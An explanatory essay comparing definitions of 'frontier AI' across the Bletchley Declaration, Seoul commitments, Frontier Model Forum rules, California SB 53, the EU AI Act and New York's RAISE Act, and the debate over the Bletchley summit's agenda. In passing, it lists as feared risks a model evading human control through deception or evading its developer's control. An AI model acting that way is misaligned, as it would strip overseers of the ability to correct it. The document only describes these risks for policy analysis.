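# How governments, industry bodies and laws define "frontier AI"

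## What a definition of frontier AI has to decide

"Frontier AI" is a policy term for the small group of AI models that governments and AI companies single out for extra testing, reporting or oversight. It entered policy in 2023. Summits, industry bodies and legislatures define it differently, so the same model can count as frontier AI under one definition but not another.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is frontier AI under one definition but not another. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed by 28 countries and the European Union and published by the UK government, applies the term to highly capable models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". GPT-4 was among the most advanced models at the time, so it qualified. Under *California SB 53* (2025), a state statute, a frontier model is one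 whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass that threshold, in February 2025, so GPT-4 is not a frontier model in California. The EU's AI Act does not use the word "frontier", but under it regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. The research group Epoch AI counted 33 models at or above that threshold by June 2025, starting with GPT-4, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining frontier model*.

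### The basic terms

Most of these texts start from the *foundation model*. A developer trains one on a very large and varied body of text, computer code and often images, using a simple task, usually predicting the next word or part of a word. A model that does this well can also answer questions, translate, summarise and write programs, and the developer or a customer can adapt it to further uses. SB 53 defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. The EU's legal term, "general-purpose AI model", means much the same thing. A *narrow model* does one task or a small family of tasks, such as forecasting the weather or predicting the shapes of proteins.

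A definition that refers to broad training data has to say what counts as broad. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested counting data as broad if they are relevant to many economically or strategically useful tasks. A general web crawl would qualify, but a set of weather records would not. The researchers thought this wording might be too vague for a regulation, and proposed that a regulator could instead list types of model, or behaviours such as competently answering questions on many topics.

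*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform while training a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. A cluster of chips that performs 10^19 operations a second would need about 12 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and about 116 days to reach 10^26.

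Lawmakers use compute as a proxy for what a model will be able to do, which they cannot measure directly. Models trained with more compute have reliably made better predictions on their training task, and they tend to do better on many related tasks. The link is weaker for any single ability. Anderljung and colleagues stress that a particular skill can appear or improve suddenly as models grow, and that nobody can rigorously forecast this. But compute has practical advantages over any test of ability. Developers plan it in advance, so they know before training starts whether a rule will apply, and outsiders can check it. It is also expensive. At 2023 prices, they estimated that 10^26 FLOP would cost close to or above $100 million, so a developer who uses that much can probably afford to comply.

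The *weights* of a model are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, sometimes under a licence that restricts its use. Open-weight models are a problem for definitions that fix a model's status once, when its developer finishes training, because someone else can take a published model that is below a compute threshold and train it further until the total passes the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues noted this problem in 2023 and raised the idea of minimal requirements for the open release of models within a factor of ten or a hundred of any threshold.

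SB 53 defines *catastrophic risk* most exactly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form. The Bletchley Declaration refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but gives no figures.

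Discrimination, surveillance and misuse of personal data fall outside this idea of catastrophe, and the Center for Data Innovation points out that US states handle them in separate laws about how people use AI systems. California identifies frontier models by their compute and generality, not by catastrophic risk, which large developers must assess afterwards. Because SB 53 ties the phrase "catastrophic risk" to frontier models, a model that is not a frontier model cannot pose one in the statute's sense, whatever it does. The legislature acknowledged this gap in its findings, warning that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose such risks and need further legislation.

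### Where the term came from

The paper by Anderljung and colleagues, released on July 6, 2023, did much to bring the term into policy. Its 24 listed authors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They defined frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models" that could have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Three of them, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, put it more bluntly in a summary, describing capabilities sufficient to "severely threaten public safety and global security". The examples were helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

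The term "foundation models" excludes narrow models, even dangerous ones, because the authors thought more targeted rules would suit those better. It still covers a foundation model that someone could adapt to be dangerous in one narrow field. The definition includes the word "could" because many of the safety measures the authors wanted, such as risk assessment before training, have to start before anyone knows what the model can do.

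This differs from the everyday sense of the phrase, which is the best models now. Sexton, writing for the think tank Third Way, uses that sense when he defines frontier models as the "most advanced and capable AI models at a given time". In May 2026 he listed seven, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. On his definition there is always a frontier, even if every model on it is harmless, whereas on the 2023 paper's definition there may be no frontier models at all. According to the paper, no broadly capable model then in existence had sufficiently dangerous capabilities, so GPT-4, the best-known model of the day, was at most a doubtful case. The paper's concerns were about the next generation. A dangerous model would remain a frontier model under the paper's definition even after a rival overtook it, but it would drop off Sexton's list.

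The authors did not all agree on the definition. They acknowledged that its wording was too imprecise for regulation, and called 10^26 FLOP one simple option for a legal line, without recommending it. The definition's weakness is that someone has to make a difficult judgement about how likely a model is to be dangerous before anyone can say whether the rules apply to it. Some of the authors preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at novel and broad capabilities, which a regulator might identify by looking for models trained with more compute than any already in use. An earlier 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, on testing models for extreme risks, had also used a comparison with the most capable existing models.

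Industry and governments mostly adopted definitions that compare a model with other models. On July 26, 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body. Their joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, defined frontier models as those that exceed the most advanced existing ones. An analyst at the Futurum Group said at the time that the term was not yet widely accepted, and a June 2026 article in Just Security called it tech jargon with a "sketchy origin story". In 2023, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager acknowledged that co-authors employed by AI companies might bias their paper towards those companies' interests, and called that suspicion healthy.

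### Five questions

Anyone who writes a definition of frontier AI has to settle the same five questions, on purpose or by default:

- What is the model compared with?
- Must it be general-purpose?
- What is measured: compute, benchmark scores, dangerous abilities or money?
- Who decides whether a model is covered, and who can change the line?
- What happens to models built from other models?

A *relative definition* compares a model with the most advanced models of the time, so the boundary moves as they improve, and a model can lose its frontier status without changing. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of voluntary pledges that companies signed and the UK government published, uses a relative definition. An *absolute definition* sets a fixed line, such as an amount of compute or a level of tested ability, so a model that qualifies keeps its frontier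 status as newer models join it.

Whether a definition covers only general-purpose models matters most in biology, where a model that can do only one thing may still be dangerous. The Bletchley signatories added "relevant specific narrow AI" to their description of the frontier. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a separate, much lower interim compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, which sets out the order's wording, also points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Benchmark scores (results on standard tests) relate more directly to risk, and tests for dangerous abilities more directly still, but developers can't run either until the model exists.

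A definition can apply a financial threshold to the model or to the company. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a newly trained model only if it passed the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53 applies its financial threshold to the company, placing heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Developers count the compute themselves under a compute threshold, but a capability test gives considerable power over the result to whoever chooses and runs it. A definition also has to settle who can change the threshold. Legislatures work slowly, but their definitions have more democratic authority and are harder to overturn in court, while agencies can revise a number quickly and with more technical knowledge. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year but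 can only recommend changes to the legislature, whereas the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself.

Training compute is harder to count when one model is built from another. A developer can fine-tune an existing model by training it further, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. Another method is *distillation*, which trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs so that it gains similar abilities at much lower cost. SB 53 counts the compute from later fine-tuning towards the total. New York's RAISE Act explicitly covered distilled models until legislators removed that provision in March 2026. A small model distilled from a dangerous one may therefore have most of its abilities but fall far below the compute threshold.

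The table gives the answers to the first three questions in the main texts from 2023 to 2026.

| Date | Text | Compared with | General-purpose only? | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues | A level of danger | Yes | Possible dangerous capabilities |
| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum, founding text | Most advanced existing models | Yes | Capabilities, no test named |
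| October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110, interim rule (revoked 2025) | Fixed line | No | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Most advanced models of the day | No | Capabilities, no test named |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Most advanced models | Yes | Capabilities, no test named |
| 2024 | EU AI Act | Most advanced models, with a fixed line as presumption | Yes | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
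| 2024 | California SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | Fixed line | No | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million training cost |
| September 2025 | California SB 53 | Fixed line | Yes | 10^26 FLOP |
| March 2026 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Fixed line | Yes | 10^26 FLOP |
| June 2026 | US Executive Order 14409 | Not public | Not public | Cyber capabilities, on classified benchmarks |

The last row has gaps because the government has not published the answers. President Trump's June 2026 order set up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before release, using classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency administers, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). In August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to release the framework. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models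 the framework covers among the things nobody outside it could say.

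## Definitions that follow the state of the art

The Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul commitments and the founding text of the Frontier Model Forum all define frontier AI relative to the most advanced existing models. Their wording is nearly identical, but the small differences determine whether the category contains no models, one model or several.

### Models that "exceed" the best

In July 2023 leading AI companies twice agreed to definitions aimed at models that had not yet been released. On July 21 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, found this explicit focus on frontier models notable.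 The clause, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*, lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan among the released models that a new one has to surpass.

The Forum's founding announcement, which Google and Anthropic (2023) published in full, followed five days later. It defines frontier models as large-scale models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models".

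Read strictly, a definition that requires a frontier model to exceed the best existing model excludes every existing model. Only a model still in development can qualify, and it stops qualifying once it is finished, because it then becomes the best existing model itself. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out a similar effect in the White House commitments, which did not apply to any released system that was as capable as GPT-4 or less capable.

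This did little harm to the White House commitments, which included a promise to test systems before release, because such a promise can sensibly apply only to the next model. It was more awkward for the Forum, which used the definition to decide who could join. Membership was open to organisations that "develop and deploy" frontier models as the Forum defined them. Read strictly, that definition covered only models that did not yet exist, so none of the four founders met the membership criterion on the day they announced it.

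The definition was presumably meant more loosely, perhaps to cover any model that surpassed the best existing models when its developer released it. GPT-4 would qualify, but it would then qualify permanently, because no later release can change what it surpassed in March 2023. That fits badly with the word "currently" in the definition.

### Models that "match or exceed" the best

The UK government's definition avoids the problem of an empty category by including models that match the current best. *AI Safety Summit*, the government's introduction for people preparing for the November 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park, states that its definition builds on those of companies and civil society groups. The definition covers models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of "today's most advanced models".

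*Frontier AI*, a discussion paper the UK government published for the summit, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models. "Highly capable" adds almost nothing, because a model that matches the best is highly capable unless the best models are poor. "General-purpose" and "a wide variety of tasks" overlap heavily. Together they exclude powerful narrow systems, and the paper's examples of these are the Go program AlphaGo, the protein model AlphaFold and the image generator DALL·E 3. Whether a model qualifies depends mostly on how it compares with the most advanced models. The paper's glossary has a shorter version that omits "highly capable" and "general-purpose", and it is hard to think of a model whose status would change as a result.

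The definition compares systems with the state of the art rather than naming a technology, so it can still apply without redrafting if the technology changes. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* notes that in October 2023 the definition mainly covered very large neural networks built on the transformer architecture, the design behind most language models. It adds that future frontier systems might be built differently.

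The plural in "most advanced models" causes more trouble. If it means a group of leading models, a new model qualifies by matching the weakest of them, but the definition does not say which model that is. The discussion paper's examples are the language models underlying ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, which differed in capability. In 2023 ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 for free users and GPT-4 for paying ones, and the same paper reports that GPT-3.5 scored below most humans on calculus questions while GPT-4 scored around the median human level. A diagram of the summit's scope excludes "sub-frontier foundation models" but gives no test for distinguishing them from frontier models.

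The countries at Bletchley kept the comparison word for word, but their declaration refers to models that "could perform" a wide variety of tasks, while the British papers use "can perform". The new wording may cover models that need further training or extra tools to show their full range, though the declaration does not explain the change.

### The Seoul commitments and who signed them

In May 2024, sixteen companies at the Seoul summit adopted the UK definition with two changes. Their version covers "models or systems", and it drops the word "today's", so the comparison is with "the most advanced models". The UK government and South Korea announced the signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai.

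Adding "systems" widens the category. A system is a model together with the software around it, such as a web browser it can use or a program that breaks a large goal into steps and passes them to the model one at a time. The British discussion paper had explained that such additions can greatly improve a model at a small fraction of the original training cost. The Seoul signatories still used the most advanced models, not the most advanced systems, as the benchmark. An older model with good tools could therefore count as frontier AI by matching a newer model that has none.

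MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported in February 2025 that the chipmaker Nvidia, the start-up Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, had also signed. All the signatories committed to publishing a safety framework by the summit in France that month. These frameworks set out how a company will assess and limit severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. The eight signatories missing from the list are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI.

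Companies could use the definition to excuse a missing framework. A footnote limits every reference to models and systems in the commitments to frontier ones, so a signatory whose best model trails the leaders could argue that it has no frontier model to assess. METR's count contains no evidence that any of the eight reasoned this way.

### The Forum's twelve-month rule

By September 2024 the Frontier Model Forum had replaced its founding definition. It still uses "frontier AI" loosely for state-of-the-art general-purpose models. For purposes related to membership, however, it defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months" on a range of conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments. High-risk capability assessments test for dangerous abilities, such as giving practical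 help with work on viruses.

To illustrate the rule, suppose there are only three general-purpose models, each with a single score that everyone accepts. Model A, released in January 2025, scores 60. Model B, released in September 2025, scores 70. Model C, released in February 2026, scores 65. Each was in wide use from its release.

On 1 March 2026, A is the only model that has been out for a year. B and C both beat its score of 60, so both are frontier models, even though C, at its release, was weaker than B. On a literal reading, A is a frontier model too, because there is no other year-old model for it to beat.

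By 1 October 2026, B has been out for more than a year, so the other models now have to beat it. C scores 65 against B's 70 and drops out, even though it hasn't changed. A also scores lower than B and drops out. B stays in because the rule compares it only with other models, and A is the only other model more than a year old.

| Definition and date | A (60) | B (70) | C (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Exceed" the best existing models, 1 March 2026 | Out | Out | Out |
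| "Match or exceed" the single best model, 1 March 2026 | Out | In | Out |
| Forum's twelve-month rule, 1 March 2026 | In | In | In |
| Forum's twelve-month rule, 1 October 2026 | Out | In | Out |

More generally, a model leaves the category one year after the wide release of the first model that equals or beats it. A model that leads when it comes out therefore stays in the category for at least a year, and longer if rivals are slow to catch up. C, which trailed B from the start, stayed for about seven months. A model that comes out more than a year after an equally good one never enters the category.

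The Frontier Model Forum says it made the definition wider than the current state of the art to include more organisations that can contribute to its work. In the table, B's developer would be the only eligible company in March 2026 if only the best model counted. The twelve-month rule also admits C's developer, whose model is a little weaker but whose knowledge of safety testing may be just as useful.

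Membership in the Frontier Model Forum depends on its definition of frontier models. The criteria in the Forum's *Membership* require a firm to show that it has the expertise and resources to "develop or deploy at scale" such models. The 2023 announcement required members to do both, so a firm that mainly runs other companies' models for its customers now has a better claim to join. A member must also publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must help fund the Forum for at least three years.

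In return, members take part in the Forum's expert groups and share sensitive information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes an agreement that the member firms signed in March 2025 to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities unique to frontier AI. Representatives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI sit on the board. The organisation is small, with operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year. The definition carries no legal duties, so a developer whose model falls outside it loses only a route to membership.

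### What a moving boundary does well

A relative definition keeps the frontier group small however many capable models there are. That suited the British government in 2023. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* was a set of suggested practices for "a very small number of AI organisations" at the cutting edge. Some of the practices, such as strengthening safeguards as a model's abilities grow, were not designed for less capable systems. Asking every developer of a useful chatbot to follow them would have imposed heavy costs on firms whose models could do nothing new.

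The Center for Data Innovation applies the same argument to legislation. It argues that a fixed compute threshold covers more models as developers scale up, so rules meant for a few exceptional systems end up applying to many ordinary ones. It wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a "dynamic definition" based on capabilities relevant to the risks, with a process for regular updates.

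A definition that compares models with one another also needs less upkeep. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) collects estimates that US agencies take from six months to more than four years to issue a rule, with an average of 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration. Several generations of models can appear in that time. Under the Forum's rule, the threshold rises without a vote each time a better model has been out for a year. Developers also can't avoid the definition by training more efficiently, because the rule compares what models can do, regardless of how much computing went into them.

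In practice the Center's proposal loses part of this advantage, because the definition needs upkeep if an agency has to name the relevant capabilities and keep revising them. Some of that upkeep may be unavoidable, since a rule that refers only to "the most advanced models" leaves several practical questions open.

### Which date, which test and whose judgement

"Today" can mean the day of signing or the day when someone applies the definition. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on October 23, 2024, almost a year after the other countries agreed to it, so for New Zealand "today's most advanced models" could have meant the models of November 2023 or those of October 2024. If the date is fixed, the definition is no longer relative. In the invented example, if "today" always means January 2025, when A was the best model, then any later model that scores 60 or more is permanently frontier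 AI. The White House commitments can be read this way because they name the released models that a new one must surpass.

If the date moves, someone still has to decide when to compare models. Comparing once, at release, would make B a frontier model permanently and C never one. Under continuous comparison, B would stop being a frontier model as soon as a better one appeared. The Seoul signatories dropped "today's" but did not choose between these approaches, although they promised to assess risks across a model's whole life. A company may also have an unreleased model stronger than anything on sale, in which case no public model matches the most advanced one and only that company knows it.

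The Forum's rule settles more of this than the other definitions do, because it sets a fixed waiting period and compares models only with widely deployed ones. But it doesn't define "widely". If B's developer offered it to a few selected customers in September 2025 and to everyone in December, C would stay in the category until December 2026, three months longer than in the original example.

The choice of test matters at least as much. Suppose the scores in the example are averages of two tests, one in programming and one in biology. B averages 70 (80 in programming and 60 in biology), C averages 65 (55 and 75), and A averages 60 (65 and 55). C drops out in October 2026 if the average is used, but stays if only biology counts, because it beats both year-old models on that test. The Forum's rule allows conventional benchmarks "or" high-risk capability assessments and has no provision for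 cases where they disagree.

C might also lead on a single specialised test, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions with images on practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. The biosecurity group SecureBio developed it with money from the AI Safety Fund, which the Forum's founding members helped to finance. If leading on one test of dangerous knowledge is enough, the category will include more models than it would if it were based on average scores, and it will probably be more useful. If a model has to lead in every subject, there may be no frontier model in a year when different companies lead in different subjects.

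Scores also depend on how people run the test. The British discussion paper notes that asking a model to work through a problem step by step significantly improves its results in mathematics and logic, and that better tools can also help. A gap of five points between B and C could come from the testers' prompts. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* says that benchmarks that accurately measure the complex abilities of general-purpose models are notoriously difficult to create. This difficulty matters more for a law than for membership in an industry body, because a company might go to court over a few points.

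Someone also has to judge which developers and models meet such a definition. Firms that want to join the Forum submit evidence to an organisation whose board represents its existing members, so the leading developers have a say in which other firms count as leading. They have an interest in keeping the group small, although the Forum has chosen to widen its definition. The Seoul commitments do not make anyone responsible for deciding whether a given model is frontier AI. The signatories agreed to consult trusted outsiders, including their home governments as appropriate, on the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, but each company decides which models to assess.

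Before the Bletchley summit, the UK government said it was working to identify exactly where the frontier lay. Its testing body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), makes that judgement when deciding what to study. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* concentrates on language models released between 2022 and October 2025 that AISI considered to represent the frontier and to be the most likely to see high-stakes use. A public body with access to the models is better placed than a trade association to make this choice, but the choice imposed no duties on companies.

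### When a dangerous model drops out

The invented example shows a more serious problem than any of these. If model C could help someone make a biological weapon in March 2026, it still can in October, when it is no longer a frontier model, and by then more people may be using it. A model's ranking is a poor guide to its danger if the harm it can do depends on its own abilities.

This affects only who may join under the Forum's rule, but it could affect safety work under the Seoul commitments, because the companies' promises cover only frontier models. A company that read the definition literally could stop monitoring a model as soon as a rival's model overtook it, even while customers were still using it. That would be hard to reconcile with the promise to assess risks across a model's life. To preserve that promise, a reader would have to treat frontier status as permanent.

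The same problem arises for models that never reach the frontier. The British annex on future risks predicted that open-source models would almost certainly improve while remaining behind the frontier. An open-weight model that reaches B's level two years after B came out has B's abilities, but it never counts as frontier AI if the definition strictly compares it with the best models of its day. If those abilities are dangerous, the later model may be more worrying, because its developer cannot withdraw the copies that other people already have.

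Defenders of the relative approach can reply that it exists to catch unknown capabilities first. In its introduction to the summit, the UK government stressed that the abilities of coming models are very hard to predict, sometimes even for the people who build them. Its *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives the aim of ensuring that Britain and the world are "not caught off guard" by progress at the frontier. On this view, regulators with limited staff should look hardest at the models that can do things no earlier model could. By October 2026, testers have had a year to study B, which is stronger than C, so they should have a fair idea of what a model at C's level can do.

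Some existing laws treat unfamiliar products more strictly than familiar ones. *Legal Considerations* cites the US Toxic Substances Control Act, which prohibits manufacturing a "new chemical substance" without a licence. A substance is new if it is not on a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency. A definition of frontier AI could similarly exclude models once regulators understood them well enough. Van Arsdale and Frazier draw a parallel with generic medicines, which get a less rigorous review if their makers can show that they are sufficiently similar to a drug the Food and Drug Administration has already approved.

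These precedents only partly support the reply. A chemical on the agency's list can still be poisonous, and patients can rely on a generic drug because regulators examined the original and found it acceptable. Familiarity helps if somebody has examined the product and acted on the result, which the relative definitions do not require. C leaves the Forum's category once B has been out for a year, even if nobody has tested either model for dangerous abilities. A definition based on what regulators know would need either a regulator to decide when a model is well understood or some proxy for that knowledge, and *Legal Considerations* concedes that such a definition might be difficult to put into practice.

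A relative definition is therefore reasonable for choosing which models to test first, but weak for choosing which ones need safeguards. Developers who want the safeguards to last can tie them to what a model can do, as the companies' own frameworks try to. Choosing what to test also needs some care, because older models can have undiscovered abilities. The British discussion paper reports that researchers and users frequently discover abilities in released models that testing before release had missed, and that a wide range of people can cheaply add new ones with better tools or further training. C's developer or its customers might find a new ability in it in 2027, months after it left the category.

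## Which risks the 2023 summit's definition put on the agenda

At Bletchley the British government used its definition of frontier AI to choose which models delegates would discuss, and that choice strongly influenced which harms they would discuss. The government's introduction to the summit defined AI safety very broadly, as preventing or reducing any harm from AI, deliberate or accidental, to anyone from one person to the whole world, including psychological and economic harm. A bank's unfair loan decision would count. Yet the agenda had only two main headings: misuse, such as an attacker using new AI capabilities to make a biological weapon, and loss of control, where advanced systems stop acting in line with human values and intentions. The government left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to other processes.

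### From a list of models to a list of harms

Limiting the summit to frontier AI excluded most of the software that people were complaining about in 2023. Programs that screen job applicants or score borrowers are narrow and often fairly simple, and the government wanted to discuss narrow systems only if they had potentially dangerous capabilities.

The government acknowledged that large chatbots, which run on frontier models, can give prejudiced answers. Its definition of frontier AI was therefore not enough to keep discrimination off the main agenda, so it also limited its focus to the harms "most likely to be realised at the frontier". Discrimination did not meet this condition because old and simple models can discriminate too. When the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, drew up recommendations for the summit, it understood the scope to cover only risks largely specific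 to frontier models.

The definition of frontier AI could not have settled the agenda without that second condition. The UK government's discussion paper, published on October 25, 2023, used the same definition but included sections on degradation of the information environment, labour market disruption, and bias.

An earlier official definition fits the agenda better. In September 2023 the government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its explanation of the new name, quoted in Making Science Public's blog post *Frontier AI: Tracing the origin of a concept* (2023), repeated almost word for word the definition based on dangerous capabilities that Anderljung, Schuett and Trager had published in July. An agenda of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control follows directly from a definition that includes danger to the public. By late October the government had replaced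 the danger clause with a comparison to the most advanced models, but it kept an agenda that suited the older wording, so it had to connect the two by arguing that unknown capabilities appear first in the most advanced models.

### Why the government left the other harms out

The UK government said its reason was that other bodies were already working on the wider harms. These included the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI (a group of governments that cooperate on AI policy) and the G7 countries' Hiroshima AI Process. For domestic work, it cited its white paper on AI regulation. It wanted the summit to complement this work without duplicating it, and to be a small, focused meeting of around 100 participants. It also denied that it was minimising the other risks. In the annex on future risks, it called the importance of mitigating present risks "very substantial" and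 referred readers to other publications that covered them.

According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, officials also justified holding a separate meeting by arguing that the existing forums either concentrated on other aspects of AI governance or consisted of advanced economies. The summit included nine countries that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates.

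This is a good reason for inviting those countries, but it weakens the case for leaving bias and misinformation to the existing forums. Kenya and Nigeria could discuss bioweapons at Bletchley, but the British government had left discrimination to forums they did not belong to. Of those countries, only Ukraine, as a member of the Council of Europe, had a seat in one of the bodies on the British list.

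The domestic half of the argument had a similar weakness, because the government was asking critics to trust its domestic processes to control systems that it was keen to use. In Amnesty International's *Global UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023), Damini Satija, who headed the organisation's work on algorithmic accountability, asked where the government had acknowledged the harms that AI was already doing. She noted that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had promoted AI tools for catching benefit fraud only a week earlier.

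### The objections

On October 30, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, coordinated it with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and the American union federation AFL-CIO, as Cantwell-Corn (2023) reported in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*.

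The signatories called the summit "a closed door event" that focused too much on speculation about remote existential risks from frontier systems. Their examples of present harm were people fired by an algorithm, people unfairly profiled for a loan because of their identity or postcode, biometric surveillance, and predictive policing that researchers had discredited. They also complained that a handful of large companies were gaining power and squeezing out small businesses and artists.

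Much of the letter concerned who would take part in the summit. The signatories wanted the communities most exposed to these harms to take part as equals, and they objected that the companies building frontier systems were helping to write the rules for them. *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home*, by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, also criticised the guest list for having very few places for civil society. The government had held a roundtable with civil society groups and four official events before the summit, but these did not give the groups a place in the main discussions.

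Other critics doubted that the risks on the agenda were real. Jack Stilgoe, who studies responsible innovation and was taking part in the summit, wrote in October that they were "mostly imaginary" and that the government had let the AI industry set the agenda. The roboticist Noel Sharkey saw no evidence of an existential threat and thought looking for one distracted from inaccurate and prejudiced systems already in use in policing and job interviews. Making Science Public collected both remarks.

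Some people in the industry were sceptical too. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, complained that the field was rife with "wild speculations" and dubious studies. Spyscape's *Threat Assessment* reports that he still welcomed Britain's new AI Safety Institute because he expected it to produce hard data.

Good tests of frontier models could show whether LeCun or Sharkey was right about the evidence. The open letter raises a different disagreement, which such tests would not settle, because someone could accept every claim about bioweapons and still think that a person just fired by an algorithm should be heard first.

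### The organisers' reply and the case for a narrow agenda

The organisers responded partly by adding to the programme. Before the summit, the UK government promised in *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* that delegates would also discuss election disruption, bias, crime and online safety, as effects of bringing frontier AI into society. Afterwards, ministers told the UK Parliament that the summit had included substantive discussion of disinformation and of AI worsening existing inequalities. The chair's summary, which the UK government published, records that participants disagreed about which risks should come first, and describes work on frontier risks and work on existing harms as "not mutually exclusive".

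Governments can do both, but that is harder at a two-day meeting with about 100 places, where each added subject or guest leaves less room for others. Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit, defended the order of priorities more directly. His *What does the future of AI look like?* describes misuse and loss of control as the areas with the biggest potential risk for the global community.

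Some supporters wanted the agenda to be narrower still. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals published in October, ahead of the summit, praised the focus on frontier systems and extinction risk but judged that voluntary measures would be insufficient if they did not address extinction. Under its criteria, an adequate summit would get every participant to acknowledge that continued frontier development carried a risk of extinction and to agree in principle that governments must limit the further scaling of models. The Bletchley Declaration fell short of that standard because its signatories warned of catastrophic harm but did not mention extinction or agree to any such limits.

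The general argument for a narrow scope is that different problems need different tools. In Albergotti (2024), *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, objects to using the same name for preventing that and for making banks' AI lend fairly. The Center for Data Innovation wants lawmakers to make the same distinction in US statutes.

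This is a persuasive argument for having two sets of rules. But the open letter was about which set should get the prime minister's attention and the first global summit, and the argument doesn't settle that.

### What the word "frontier" suggests

In *The harms of terminology* (2024), published in the journal *AI and Ethics*, Gina Helfrich urged readers to reject the term "frontier AI" altogether. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, she objected that the idea focuses effort on speculative national security risks, but the term spread anyway because people found it useful.

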